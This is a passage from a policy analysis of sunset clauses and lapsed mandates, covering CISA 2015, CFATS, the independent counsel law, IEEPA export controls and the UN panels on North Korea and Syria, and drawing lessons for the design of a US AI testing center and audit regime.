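| September 30, 2025 | The ten-year term ended and the protections lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed the law until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The law lapsed again, for several days |
| February 3, 2026 | A spending act renewed it until September 30, 2026 |
| September 2, 2026 | A stopgap spending act moved the date to December 11, 2026 |
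| December 8, 2026 | House members introduced another stopgap with a further extension |

CISA 2015 first lapsed for 43 days, during a government shutdown (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*). The February act that renewed it was retroactive to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the law's expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The same bill extended the Environmental Protection Agency's unrelated power to charge fees under a chemical safety law (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). If December 11 passes without another extension, CISA 2015 will lapse for a third time. The newest House bill would fund the government through March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major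 cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

Paul was again the main obstacle, this time as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. In 2025 he canceled a committee session expected to take up the renewal, and he blocked Peters's attempts to pass a bill by unanimous consent. He would accept a long extension only with an amendment to protect free speech. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten social media companies in order to restrict what people say.

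Paul was angry about how the cyber-defense agency, under President Biden, had tried to influence the moderation of posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Peters accused him of confusing the agency with the law, which share the initials CISA. The law does encourage companies to talk privately with the government, and a senator who distrusts such contacts could reasonably want limits on them. But it covers technical data about attacks, and Paul's amendment was about speech. Paul said he would support a long-term renewal if the Senate adopted his amendment.

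Almost everyone else with a say wanted the law to continue. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved an extension through 2035, Peters had two bipartisan bills to do the same, and the Trump administration repeatedly asked for an extension of several years. In November 2026 business groups began a new campaign to put a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups included banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

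### Did companies share less?

Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* explains that companies could still lawfully share information during the lapse but could no longer rely on the act's protections. This gave cautious lawyers a reason to tell their companies to stop sharing, but the evidence that they did so is mixed.

About a month into the lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cyber-defense agency, said information sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, disagreed, telling Inside Cybersecurity (2025) that companies were already sharing less and that legal reviews would reduce sharing further the longer the lapse continued. He did not expect harm in October 2025 but thought it would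 become evident in 2026.

An opinion article in CyberScoop, citing preliminary data from industry groups and federal partners, claimed that shared signs of attack had fallen by more than 70 percent. It also linked slower coordination to a 12 percent rise in ransomware activity on healthcare networks. The 70 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Andersen's account. The ransomware figure covers only a few weeks, and ransomware attacks can rise for many reasons.

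Andersen had a reason to sound reassuring, and Schwartz's members wanted the law back. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange information about attacks, is probably the most useful source. He also wanted the law renewed, which gave him a reason to stress the harm, but a year after the original expiry he told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. Computer Weekly also considered the effect of the first lapse limited.

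This may be because companies that had exchanged data for years already had agreements and knew the people at the other end. They could also expect Congress to restore the protections, perhaps retroactively, which it did. Daniel thought the uncertainty had done more to discourage organizations that had not yet started sharing or were thinking of sharing more. If so, counting what existing members exchange would miss much of the damage.

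Budget cuts again make it hard to isolate the effect of the lapse. Daniel noticed that the cyber-defense agency was sending fewer alerts and that the government's standards institute was adding context to only some newly found software flaws. He blamed a lack of staff and money for both.

The repeated deadlines did not lead Congress to update the law either. Daniel argued that the existing definitions could cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that the law should also deal explicitly with distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model by training another on its answers. He wanted a medium-term extension to give Congress time to add this. Each short extension kept the 2015 wording and led to another fight over the expiration date, which Daniel said was distracting people from other cybersecurity questions.

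The deadlock may end in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who is expected to replace Paul as committee chair, co-sponsored one of Peters's ten-year bills.

### The independent counsel law

Congress created independent counsels in 1978, after President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Under the Ethics in Government Act, the attorney general looked into credible allegations against the president and other senior officials. If the allegations needed further investigation, a panel of three judges appointed a prosecutor from outside the Justice Department. The administration could not remove that prosecutor at will. The law would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

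Congress renewed the independent counsel law twice. The first renewal made it somewhat harder to trigger an investigation, and the second limited the attorney general's discretion to avoid one. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1988. By then Lawrence Walsh was investigating the Iran-contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to support rebels in Nicaragua. Many Republicans thought Walsh's investigation was taking too long and costing too much. Senate Republicans resisted another renewal, and the law lapsed in December 1992.

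Walsh carried on because the law let counsels finish their existing cases, but nobody could appoint a new counsel under it. The gap became awkward in January 1994, when President Clinton faced questions about Whitewater, a failed land investment in Arkansas. Attorney General Janet Reno appointed Robert Fiske to investigate under the Justice Department's own rules. Congress revived the law that June, 18 months after it lapsed, and added controls on spending. In August the judges replaced Fiske with Kenneth Starr because the administration Fiske was investigating had appointed him.

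Starr's investigation spread from the land deal to Clinton's relationship with a White House intern, and the House impeached the president in December 1998. Democrats now had the same complaints about Starr that Republicans had had about Walsh. The law was due to expire on June 30, 1999.

This time Congress examined the law properly, and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee held a series of hearings that spring. Reno, who had supported renewal in 1993, told the senators that she had changed her mind. Starr, who owed his position to the law, also advised against renewing it. The American Bar Association had reached the same conclusion in February. Critics thought that a prosecutor with one target, no fixed budget and no competing cases would be tempted to keep investigating. A few senators from both parties proposed a narrower version, but it did not pass, and the law expired.

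The Justice Department had new regulations ready as a replacement. They allowed the attorney general to appoint a *special counsel* when the department had a conflict of interest, and to dismiss one for misconduct or another good reason. Robert Mueller investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election under these rules.

The replacement for the independent counsel law gave prosecutors less independence, and its legal basis has proved less secure. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed criminal charges against Donald Trump after finding that no statute authorized the attorney general to appoint the special counsel who had brought them, though other courts had accepted such appointments. Nobody can measure what the country lost or gained when the law ended, because we can't know which officials an independent counsel would have investigated since. But Congress has not revived the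 law in more than 25 years, under presidents of both parties.

### A judgment on the program, or a side effect?

| Power | When it lapsed | Main obstacle to renewal | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical security program | July 2023 | One senator wanted another bill attached | The program had not returned by September 2026 |
| Cyber information-sharing law | September 2025 and January 2026 | The same senator wanted a provision on speech | Congress passed three short extensions |
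| Independent counsel law | December 1992 | Senate Republicans objected, partly over one investigation | Congress revived the law in June 1994 |
| Independent counsel law | June 1999 | Few people in either party still defended it | Justice Department rules replaced it |

Only the 1999 expiry was clearly a judgment on the program. By then Congress had 21 years of experience with the law, and officials from both parties had been investigated under it. People who had used the law testified about its faults, and a substitute was ready.

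Letting the law expire also spared Congress a vote to abolish the office while Starr was still at work, which would have looked like an attempt to protect the president. A defender of lasting mandates could reply that such broad agreement would eventually have led to repeal anyway, and that may be right.

The 1992 lapse is harder to classify. Republicans had real objections to how the law worked, but they raised them when it was being used against a Republican administration, and Congress revived the law when there was a Democrat to investigate. Together, the two lapses suggest that legislators judge an oversight power more fairly after it has been used against both parties.

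CFATS and the cyber law lapsed mostly because Paul was pursuing other aims. He criticized CFATS on its merits, but in both cases he was willing to accept renewal in return for something else. The House appears to value CFATS, since it voted 409 to 1 to renew it. In the Senate, however, a bill that cannot pass by unanimous consent needs days of debate and votes, and few small programs are important enough to get them. This may explain why Congress has not revived CFATS in more than three years, though a supporter of sunset clauses might take the delay as a sign that members don't value the program.

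### What AI oversight has in common with these cases

An AI testing center would depend on voluntary cooperation and confidential information, as the sharing of cyberattack data among companies does. Those companies' experience suggests that a lapse of a few weeks might do limited harm. Developers that already worked with the center might continue if they trusted its staff and expected Congress to act. A developer that had never shared a model would have more reason to wait. Sharing a model during a lapse would also be riskier than sharing cyberattack data, because an unreleased model can be worth far more than a list of suspicious internet addresses. A retroactive law cannot make leaked secrets confidential again.

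The CFATS lapse is the better guide to what a long gap in authority could do. The program's voluntary part continued, but companies could not replace the watchlist checks because only the government had the list. Some tests of AI models may have the same problem, since a developer can hire its own biologists but cannot easily check a model's answers against classified knowledge about weapons. An expired center's test records could also become useless, as the old CFATS inspection data did, unless another office was responsible for maintaining them.

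Nearly all the chemical security positions were still filled more than a year after the lapse, so the staffing evidence is less worrying than it first looks. But AI specialists may leave sooner, and each departure would affect a center with a few dozen experts more than an agency with 214 people.

Other features of AI make a lapse more dangerous than it was for chemical plants. A fence that met the standard in July 2023 was probably still in place that autumn. But regulators can learn little about a new AI model from a report on its predecessor, and developers could release several new models during a lapse as short as the 43-day one in 2025. However, only a few companies develop the most advanced models, compared with 3,200 high-risk chemical sites, so a department could more easily continue some testing through individual agreements.

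AI oversight also lacks most of the conditions that made the 1999 decision sound. The center in the June draft would have a record of three years instead of 21, perhaps mostly under one party's control of the White House. It would also have no ready substitute like the Justice Department's regulations, except whatever testing developers agreed to.

The same draft would extend the cyber information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), so its sponsors seem to have accepted the case for a longer term in one area.

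## Who may extend a mandate

Rand Paul could hold up two security laws because only Congress could extend them, and the Senate needed his cooperation to act quickly. A law with an end date can instead let a minister extend the mandate with parliament's approval, leave the decision to the executive alone, or even give it to the body itself. For an international body, a council of governments usually decides. In each case, the body closes if those who must agree to an extension do not act.

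### How an end date creates vetoes

An end date replaces the power to block a repeal with the power to block a renewal. Gersen notes that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to try to repeal it in the second year, because blocking its renewal in the third takes less effort.

Renewal becomes less likely as more people can block it. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* identifies three people whose views matter most in Congress: the president, the median member of the House majority, and the 60th senator, who decides whether a bill can overcome a filibuster. A committee chair who can keep the bill from a vote is a fourth. Suppose each of the four agrees to a renewal with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance of one renewal is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and the chance of three in a row is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. A center with three-year terms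 would therefore have about a 72 percent chance of closing by the end of its ninth year.

The table applies the same probability to other rules.

| Rule | Body survives one decision | Body survives three |
|---|---|---|
| The executive alone extends the mandate | 90% | 73% |
| Either of two institutions can stop a silent renewal | 81% | 53% |
| Four people must all agree to renew | 66% | 28% |
| Any three of the four can renew | 95% | 85% |
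| The mandate lasts unless all four agree to repeal it | 99.99% | 99.97% |

The last row assumes that anyone who would refuse renewal would also vote for repeal. Some people refuse renewal only to get something in return for their vote, so the true chance of repeal would be even lower.

In practice, the four rarely decide independently. A renewal succeeds 90 percent of the time if they belong to one party and always decide alike, but only 60 percent of the time if no two of them ever refuse the same renewal. The figure for three renewals is even less certain, because it is calculated as if each renewal were independent of the others. The same people often hold the same offices three years later, and if their views never changed, the chance of three renewals would be 66 percent, the same as the chance of one.

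The 0.9 isn't fixed either, because having a veto can make a person less likely to agree. Someone whose consent is required can demand something in return for it, as Paul did.

### Legislatures and ministers

Requiring a new law to extend a mandate makes it harder for an executive to keep a body going because it is convenient, and it lets legislators change the body's powers when they renew it. But it also exposes the renewal to the kind of bargaining and delay that ended the chemical security program, and it lets the governor or president who has to sign the renewal veto it, as in Oklahoma.

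A legislature can require a new law to renew a mandate but remove some of the vetoes that could block it. According to Gersen, Senator Edward Kennedy unsuccessfully proposed in 1979 that the president send Congress recommendations on groups of related agencies each year. If the committees had not acted within a year, the recommendations would have gone automatically to a floor vote in each chamber. In the example above, removing the committee chair's veto would raise the chance of one renewal to 73 percent and of three renewals to 39 percent.

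In a parliamentary system, a law can let a minister extend a mandate by an order that parliament approves. This takes far less time than passing a new law. Members usually cannot amend the order, so they must choose between keeping the body as it is and losing it. They are unlikely to refuse, because the minister's party usually has the votes to approve the order. A minister who wants to end the body can let its mandate expire by not presenting an order.

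The US Congress once tried a similar arrangement for deportations. Under a 1948 law, the attorney general could cancel a deportation only if both chambers passed a resolution of approval, which did not go to the president. This proved almost as burdensome as passing a separate law for each person. Congress later reversed the default, so the attorney general's decision stood unless one chamber objected.

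That rule led to the U.S. Supreme Court case *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. In December 1975 the House passed a resolution against letting Chadha and five other people stay. Nobody had printed the resolution or made it available to other members before the vote.

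The justices ruled seven to two that the House could not do this alone. Its vote had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and such a change requires the agreement of both chambers and presentation to the president. Once Congress has delegated a power by law, it must abide by that delegation until another law changes it. Justice Powell agreed with the result but wanted a narrower ruling, because Congress had put similar vetoes into hundreds of statutes since the 1930s.

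Justice White argued in dissent that if neither chamber objected, both had in effect approved. The EU's tacit renewal rests on much the same idea, but the US Supreme Court rejected White's argument. Under that ruling, a US law could not safely let a committee end a mandate, or let Congress extend one by a resolution that never goes to the president.

Congress still has several lawful options, including time limits on authorizations and formal reporting requirements, both of which the majority mentioned. The majority also compared what remained of the deportation law to a "report and wait" rule. Under such a rule, an official reports a decision to Congress, and the decision takes effect after a set period unless Congress passes a law to stop it. This is a weak check on extensions because the president can veto that law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

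According to a footnote in the ruling, the Constitution's drafters also discussed whether presidents should be able to veto repeals. Madison predicted that legislatures would soon get around such vetoes by limiting the duration of doubtful laws, so that they would "require renewal instead of repeal".

### The executive alone

An executive that can extend a mandate on its own can quickly prevent an accidental lapse, but it can also renew bodies that flatter it and let those that criticize it expire. The heads of US agencies already have this power over many of their advisory committees.

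Presidents have sometimes kept an expired law working even though they had no power to extend it. The Export Administration Act of 1979 governed exports of dual-use goods, which have both commercial and military applications. Congress often postponed the act's end date, but sometimes too late, leaving gaps of a few days to many years. Three days before the act expired again on August 20, 2001, President George W. Bush ordered the Commerce Department to keep enforcing its export regulations as if they were in full force.

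Bush relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate certain foreign transactions during a national emergency. He declared an emergency because the export law had expired and no other law controlled exports. Congress did not pass a lasting replacement until 2018, so emergency orders kept the controls in place for 17 years. The orders may have made it easier for Congress to delay a replacement, since officials and exporters could carry on much as before.

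Courts mostly accepted this. Federal appeals courts held in 1987 and 2001 that the emergency law gave the government authority to keep enforcing the export rules. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit even let the Commerce Department withhold export data under a confidentiality provision of the expired act, reasoning that Congress had long known about the emergency orders and gone along with them.

The limits became clearer in the D.C. Circuit's *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010). The department had fined Micei, a Macedonian company, $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years over transactions in 2003. It told the company to appeal directly to the D.C. Circuit, as the expired act provided. The judges found that they had no power to hear the case, because the provision for such appeals had expired with the rest of the act and only Congress, not the president, can give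 a court jurisdiction. They transferred the petition to a lower court.

An emergency order can keep many of an expired law's rules in force, but not everything that came with them. In this case, Micei only had to start in a different court. Another company could lose more if its only right to a hearing was in the expired law.

The method would work badly for an AI testing center. IEEPA covers dealings with a foreign element, so it might support an order against exporting a model, but it would be hard to use for licensing American auditors or testing a model that an American company meant to release at home. The courts may also be reading the law more strictly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize a president to impose tariffs, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The law's text supports export restrictions more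 firmly, so that ruling does not undo the earlier ones, but a president who tried to revive an entire AI agency under IEEPA could expect a serious challenge.

### The body itself

A body's staff know best how much work remains, and a body that could extend its own mandate would never lapse just because legislators ran out of time. But the staff also have jobs and reputations to protect, and almost any agency can find more work to do.

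Self-extension also conflicts with the idea of delegated power, because the end date is part of what the legislature granted. If a body given three years can extend its mandate to six, the legislature's limit does not bind it. The judges in Micei's case reasoned similarly that the president could not pass on a power that Congress had never given him.

The conflict disappears if the legislature allows a short extension and sets its maximum length. For example, a law could let a review panel take up to 60 extra days if most of its members certify that they cannot finish their report on time. The panel would then be using a power the legislature gave it. The law should allow only one such extension and bar the panel from starting new work during it.

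### International councils

If a council of governments decides on renewal, no single country can extend an international body's mandate for its own purposes. But if some members have vetoes, any one of them can end the body by blocking renewal. In the UN Security Council, a resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. Russia has used its veto to end two investigative bodies.

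For 14 years, the UN Security Council unanimously renewed the mandate of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions against North Korea over its nuclear weapons program. In March 2024, the council postponed the renewal vote by six days for more negotiations. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) noted the day before the vote that these had produced no new text. On March 28, 13 members voted to extend the mandate for another year, China abstained and Russia vetoed the extension, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The panel closed at the end of April.

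The 14 renewals do not fit the simple model. If each permanent member had agreed independently with probability 0.9, the chance of 14 renewals would have been about one in 1,600. With probability 0.99, it would have been about one in two. The members seem to have agreed for years because they shared an interest in containing North Korea's weapons. Then Russia's interest changed. The US delegate said that over the previous year the panel had begun to report on Russia's violations, and several members accused Russia of buying North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine. South Korea's delegate compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

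Russia's delegate called the panel biased and the sanctions out of date, and complained that only North Korea faced sanctions with no end date and no provision for changing them. A government could reasonably want to review such old sanctions, but closing the panel did nothing to update them, and the panel could report on violations whether or not the sanctions were wise.

The sanctions stayed in force because they had no end date. Russia could close the panel with its own veto, but to lift the sanctions it would have needed a resolution that the United States did not veto. According to South Korea's delegate, Russia had offered to renew the panel if the council put a one-year sunset clause on all the sanctions. Russia could have ended the sanctions a year later by vetoing their renewal.

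Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement called the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024, according to the copy of their *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026) on the website Mr. Sanctions. The team does not need the Security Council's approval, so Russia cannot veto it. But neither Russia nor China belongs to it, and it depends on its members' own information and public sources. In *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), the team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working abroad in breach of the sanctions, in at least 17 countries. It warned 35 governments before publishing and gave them a chance to respond. North Korea dismissed the team as a US-backed "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost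 group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much the panel's closure helped North Korea evade the sanctions. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports that a human rights group in Seoul counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019. The count covers all large cargo ships, not just those carrying banned coal, and the panel was still working for more than four years of that period. The group also found that sanctioned ships docked at foreign ports up to 25 times in 2025, compared with four in 2019, but that increase also spans the years when the panel was working.

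### The chemical weapons inquiry in Syria

The UN Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism in 2015 to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war. It combined UN staff with experts from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning such weapons. By October 2016 the inquiry had blamed the armed forces of Syria, a Russian ally, for three attacks.

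| Date in 2017 | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 24 | One more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| November 16 | US draft for one more year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| November 16 | Bolivian draft for one more year | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| November 17 | Japanese draft for 30 more days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

Two days after the first veto, the inquiry blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The inquiry's mandate expired at midnight on November 17, after the Security Council failed for the fourth time in three weeks to renew it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017).

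Russia's delegate said the council could extend the inquiry if it first corrected fundamental flaws in how the inquiry worked. UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons* reports that the Bolivian draft was originally Russia's and won only four votes. Russia could not get its own terms adopted, but it could stop the other members from renewing the inquiry on theirs. Japan's 30-day extension would have given both sides time to talk, and the US delegate said its text was almost the same as part of Russia's. A member with a veto can block even a short extension that might lead to a compromise.

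In June 2018 the inquiry's supporters took the question to a meeting of the countries that belong to the chemical weapons treaty, where no country has a veto. They needed two-thirds of the votes and won by 82 to 24 despite Russia's opposition, according to DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018). The decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), required the organization's own staff to identify the attackers in cases the old inquiry had not reported on, and it set no end date.

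The new team started work in June 2019, 19 months after the old inquiry closed. Its fifth report, issued in January 2026, found that the Syrian air force had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more, according to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service. The findings came more than nine years after the attack. The gap between the two inquiries accounts for only a small part of that time, but evidence and witnesses become harder to find each month.

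### Choosing an extender for an AI body

If a national AI institute has strong powers, such as licensing auditors or delaying releases, extending its mandate should require a new law, because only the legislature can change those powers as well as extend them. The legislature could reduce the risk of an accidental lapse by guaranteeing a floor vote several months before the mandate ends. The June draft mentions reauthorization but sets no procedure for it.

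The law could also let the Commerce Secretary extend the mandate once, for up to six months, if Congress had not finished deciding whether to renew it. The Secretary would report the reasons to Congress 30 days before the extension began. This would fit the "report and wait" model from *Chadha*, as long as Congress could stop the extension only by passing a law. An automatic six-month extension would be simpler, but legislators would soon treat the later date as the real deadline.

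A Secretary's extension might also fall under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and gives Congress a quick way to overturn them by law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on AI exports. A year later the Government Accountability Office concluded that the announcement was itself a rule under the act, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If an announcement of non-enforcement can count as a rule, an order extending an agency's powers might too. A careful drafter would specify in the statute whether the act applies to extensions.

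A testing institute that cannot compel anyone needs fewer safeguards against a government too eager to extend its mandate. It would probably be enough to let a minister extend it with parliamentary approval, or the executive alone after a public report. The greater danger is that an executive may want the institute to close because of its findings. If that is the main worry, a mandate with no end date is safer than any rule about who may extend it.

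A temporary review panel may need only a few more weeks, and a legislature could take longer than that to pass an extension. It makes sense for the official who appointed the panel to grant the extension instead, but only once and at the panel's request. That official could refuse in order to suppress an embarrassing report. To prevent this, the law could let the panel publish whatever it has finished before its mandate ends, with a list of unanswered questions.

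The governments most likely to want a veto over an international AI panel's renewal are those with the leading AI developers, whose models the panel would report on. A country might support the panel for years and then block its renewal after one damaging report, much as Russia did. Renewal by a two-thirds vote would avoid this, as would a mandate that continues unless two-thirds of members vote to end it.

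But a vote cannot make the losing side cooperate. The team monitoring North Korea can carry on without Russia and China because it can use satellite images, shipping records and intelligence from its member states. An AI panel would need access to unreleased models, which it could not get from a distance. If the United States or China voted to close the panel and lost, the panel would survive, but it might never again test that country's models before release.

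## What remains valid after the mandate ends

If a mandate expires without an extension, a company that broke the law before the end date usually still owes the penalty. Much else is uncertain, because general law has few rules for matters such as the status of any auditors the body licensed or the handling of any trade secrets in its files.

### Penalties and pending cases

In *Yeaton v. United States* (1809), the Supreme Court held that nobody could enforce a penalty under an expired law unless a statute specifically allowed it. The government had seized a ship for trading illegally with Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, and the temporary law against the trade expired while an appeal was pending.

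Congress has since reversed that default. Under section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, *Repeal of statutes as affecting existing liabilities* (2023), the expiration of a temporary statute does not "release or extinguish any penalty, forfeiture, or liability" already incurred, unless the statute expressly says otherwise. Courts treat the expired law as still in force, but only for enforcing that liability. The rule works like a savings clause in every temporary law. It doesn't keep an agency open or let officials investigate new conduct, and it doesn't mention licenses or immunities.

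Britain had no such general rule for expiring laws in the 1940s, so whether a prosecution could outlast a wartime law depended on a clause in the law itself. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of 1939 expired in February 1946. Wicks had broken a regulation under the Act against assisting the enemy, but he was convicted after the Act expired. In *Wicks v Director of Public Prosecutions* (1946), seven judges in the House of Lords considered whether his conviction was valid.

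The Act had a savings clause, under which the Act's expiry "shall not affect the operation thereof as respects things previously done" (text from LawNet, a Sri Lankan government site; the Act also applied in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka). The defense argued that the clause protected only completed matters, such as earlier convictions. The judges disagreed and upheld the conviction. Read literally, the savings clause had expired with the rest of the Act, but the judges held that Parliament could not have meant that. Since 1978 Britain has had a general rule much like the American one.

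Although old prosecutions were saved, the power to make new rules lapsed with the Act, as a speaker in the House of Lords explained in Hansard (1952), the record of Parliament's debates. Parliament needed separate laws to keep some existing regulations in force. One law continued certain regulations until the end of 1947, and another needed renewing every year. An AI agency's technical rules could similarly lapse with the agency unless another law continued them.

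A legislature that forgets a savings clause can still add one before the end date. India's wartime defense law was due to last for six months after the emergency formally ended on April 1, 1946. Two days before the emergency ended, the governor-general added a savings clause by ordinance, according to Legitquest's *Rampalsingh And Others v. Emperor*. Congress could do the same by statute, but a Congress too divided to renew an agency might also fail to pass a savings clause.

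### Time to finish the work

The independent counsel law, which Congress let lapse in 1999, allowed counsels to continue with pending matters if they judged it necessary. One counsel, David Barrett, had been investigating since 1995 whether Henry Cisneros, President Clinton's housing secretary, had lied to the FBI. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in September 1999 and received a pardon in January 2001. Barrett's final report came out in January 2006, six and a half years after the law expired. The judges who appointed counsels could close an office whose work was substantially complete, but the law set no final date.

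Texas gives an agency that legislators decide not to renew a year to wind down. Its rules then expire and its records go to another state office, but a savings provision preserves earlier penalties and proceedings. The agency normally keeps its full powers during the wind-down year, so it can still start new work. For an AI regulator with the power to delay releases, this would come close to postponing the end date by a year. Barring new work during the wind-down would avoid this.

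A holdover term lets an official stay on when their appointment ends but the body continues. Federal Election Commission members can do so with no time limit, but members of the Securities and Exchange Commission may stay only until the end of the next session of Congress, which puts some pressure on the president to name a successor. Neither arrangement would help the director of the center in the June draft, because the director's office would cease to exist.

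### When officials act without authority

Suppose Commerce Department officials wrongly believe that a spending act has extended the center, and the director licenses an auditor on December 10, 2029. A developer hires the auditor in good faith. The *de facto officer doctrine* can make an official's acts binding even if the official had no valid claim to the office. The public cannot check every official's appointment, and it would be unfair to undo years of decisions because of a defect nobody had noticed.

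The de facto officer doctrine has limits. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to improperly appointed judges on a Coast Guard court because the defendant had objected in time. *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) would be a more serious problem for the developer. County commissioners in Tennessee had issued bonds to help pay for a railroad, but the state's courts found the law that created their offices unconstitutional. The Supreme Court held the bonds void because nobody can be a de facto officer in an office that does not exist.

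The auditor's license would be open to the same objection. A court might distinguish an office that once lawfully existed from one that never lawfully existed, but a developer would be unwise to count on a court doing so.

The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, once tried to prepare for losing its authority. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In December 2007 it had four members, two of whom were about to leave. The board delegated its powers to a group of three members, including one who was about to leave, so that the remaining two could act as that group's quorum. Those two decided almost 600 cases over the next 27 months.

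Two appeals courts disagreed about this arrangement on the same day in May 2009. The Seventh Circuit accepted it in a case brought by New Process Steel, while the D.C. Circuit rejected it in *Laurel Baye Healthcare v. NLRB*. The D.C. Circuit drew on the ordinary law of agents, under which an agent loses authority when the person who granted it loses theirs. It reasoned that once the board lacked a quorum, nobody could use its powers on its behalf.

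In June 2010 the Supreme Court also ruled against the two members, 5–4, in *New Process Steel v. NLRB*, but for a narrower reason. The statute required a group acting for the board to keep three members, and this one had only two. The majority did not decide whether the board's staff could keep using powers the board had delegated to them earlier. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit let regional directors keep running union elections while the board had no quorum.

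The two rulings lead to different results when a body has too few members to act. Under the reasoning in *Laurel Baye*, even routine delegated work might have to stop, whereas *New Process Steel* leaves room for staff to continue it. Neither ruling would help a center whose statute had expired, because its power to delegate would have ended too. The director could not preserve the licensing system by delegating it to a colleague just before the statute expired.

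A holdover rule might have prevented the labor board dispute by letting the chairman, whose term had ended earlier that December, stay on as the third member. Instead, a later board had to return to cases that employers were still contesting.

### A violation in month 35

The draft by Obernolte and Trahan has no savings clause for its audit rules, so enforcing them after they expire would depend mostly on section 109. Suppose again that the draft became law on December 7, 2026. On November 7, 2029, a large developer refuses to show its auditor some unredacted safety records, and it keeps refusing. The audit section expires on December 7, 2029, and the US attorney general sues on January 7, 2030.

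The draft sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. November 7 through December 6 is 30 days, so the developer could owe up to $30 million. Section 109 should preserve that liability. The developer might argue that a section that will "cease to have effect" expressly releases everyone from liability under it. That argument is weak because almost any expiry clause would then release offenders, and section 109 would have little effect.

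The developer would owe no penalty for refusing the auditor after December 6. By the day of the lawsuit it would have refused for 61 days, so the expiry would have saved it up to $31 million. The attorney general could normally also ask for an injunction, a court order to comply. After the expiry, the developer would have no duty to comply, so the court could penalize the earlier refusals but probably couldn't order the developer to let the auditor in.

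The US attorney general's office does not depend on the draft, so it could certainly bring the case. State attorneys general who had opted in to the system could probably sue too, unless the US attorney general had already sued the same developer over the same violation. But they must first notify both the US attorney general and the director of the center, and by January there would be no director. A judge would be unlikely to dismiss the case for that reason, though the developer could raise the point to delay it.

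Under the draft, the auditor could not sue, only refer the violation to those officials. If the violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer it within seven days. An auditor who reached that conclusion on December 5 would have until December 12, but the duty would end on December 7.

The evidence would be in several places.

| Who holds evidence | What they have | Difficulty after the expiry |
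|---|---|---|
| Developer | The withheld records and copies of past audit reports | The duty to keep audit reports has ended |
| Auditor | Its reports and working papers | The same, and the firm may close if audits are no longer compulsory |
| Commerce Department | Reports that the center received | The staff who understood them may have left |
| State attorneys general who opted in | Copies of audit reports | They may lack the supporting material |

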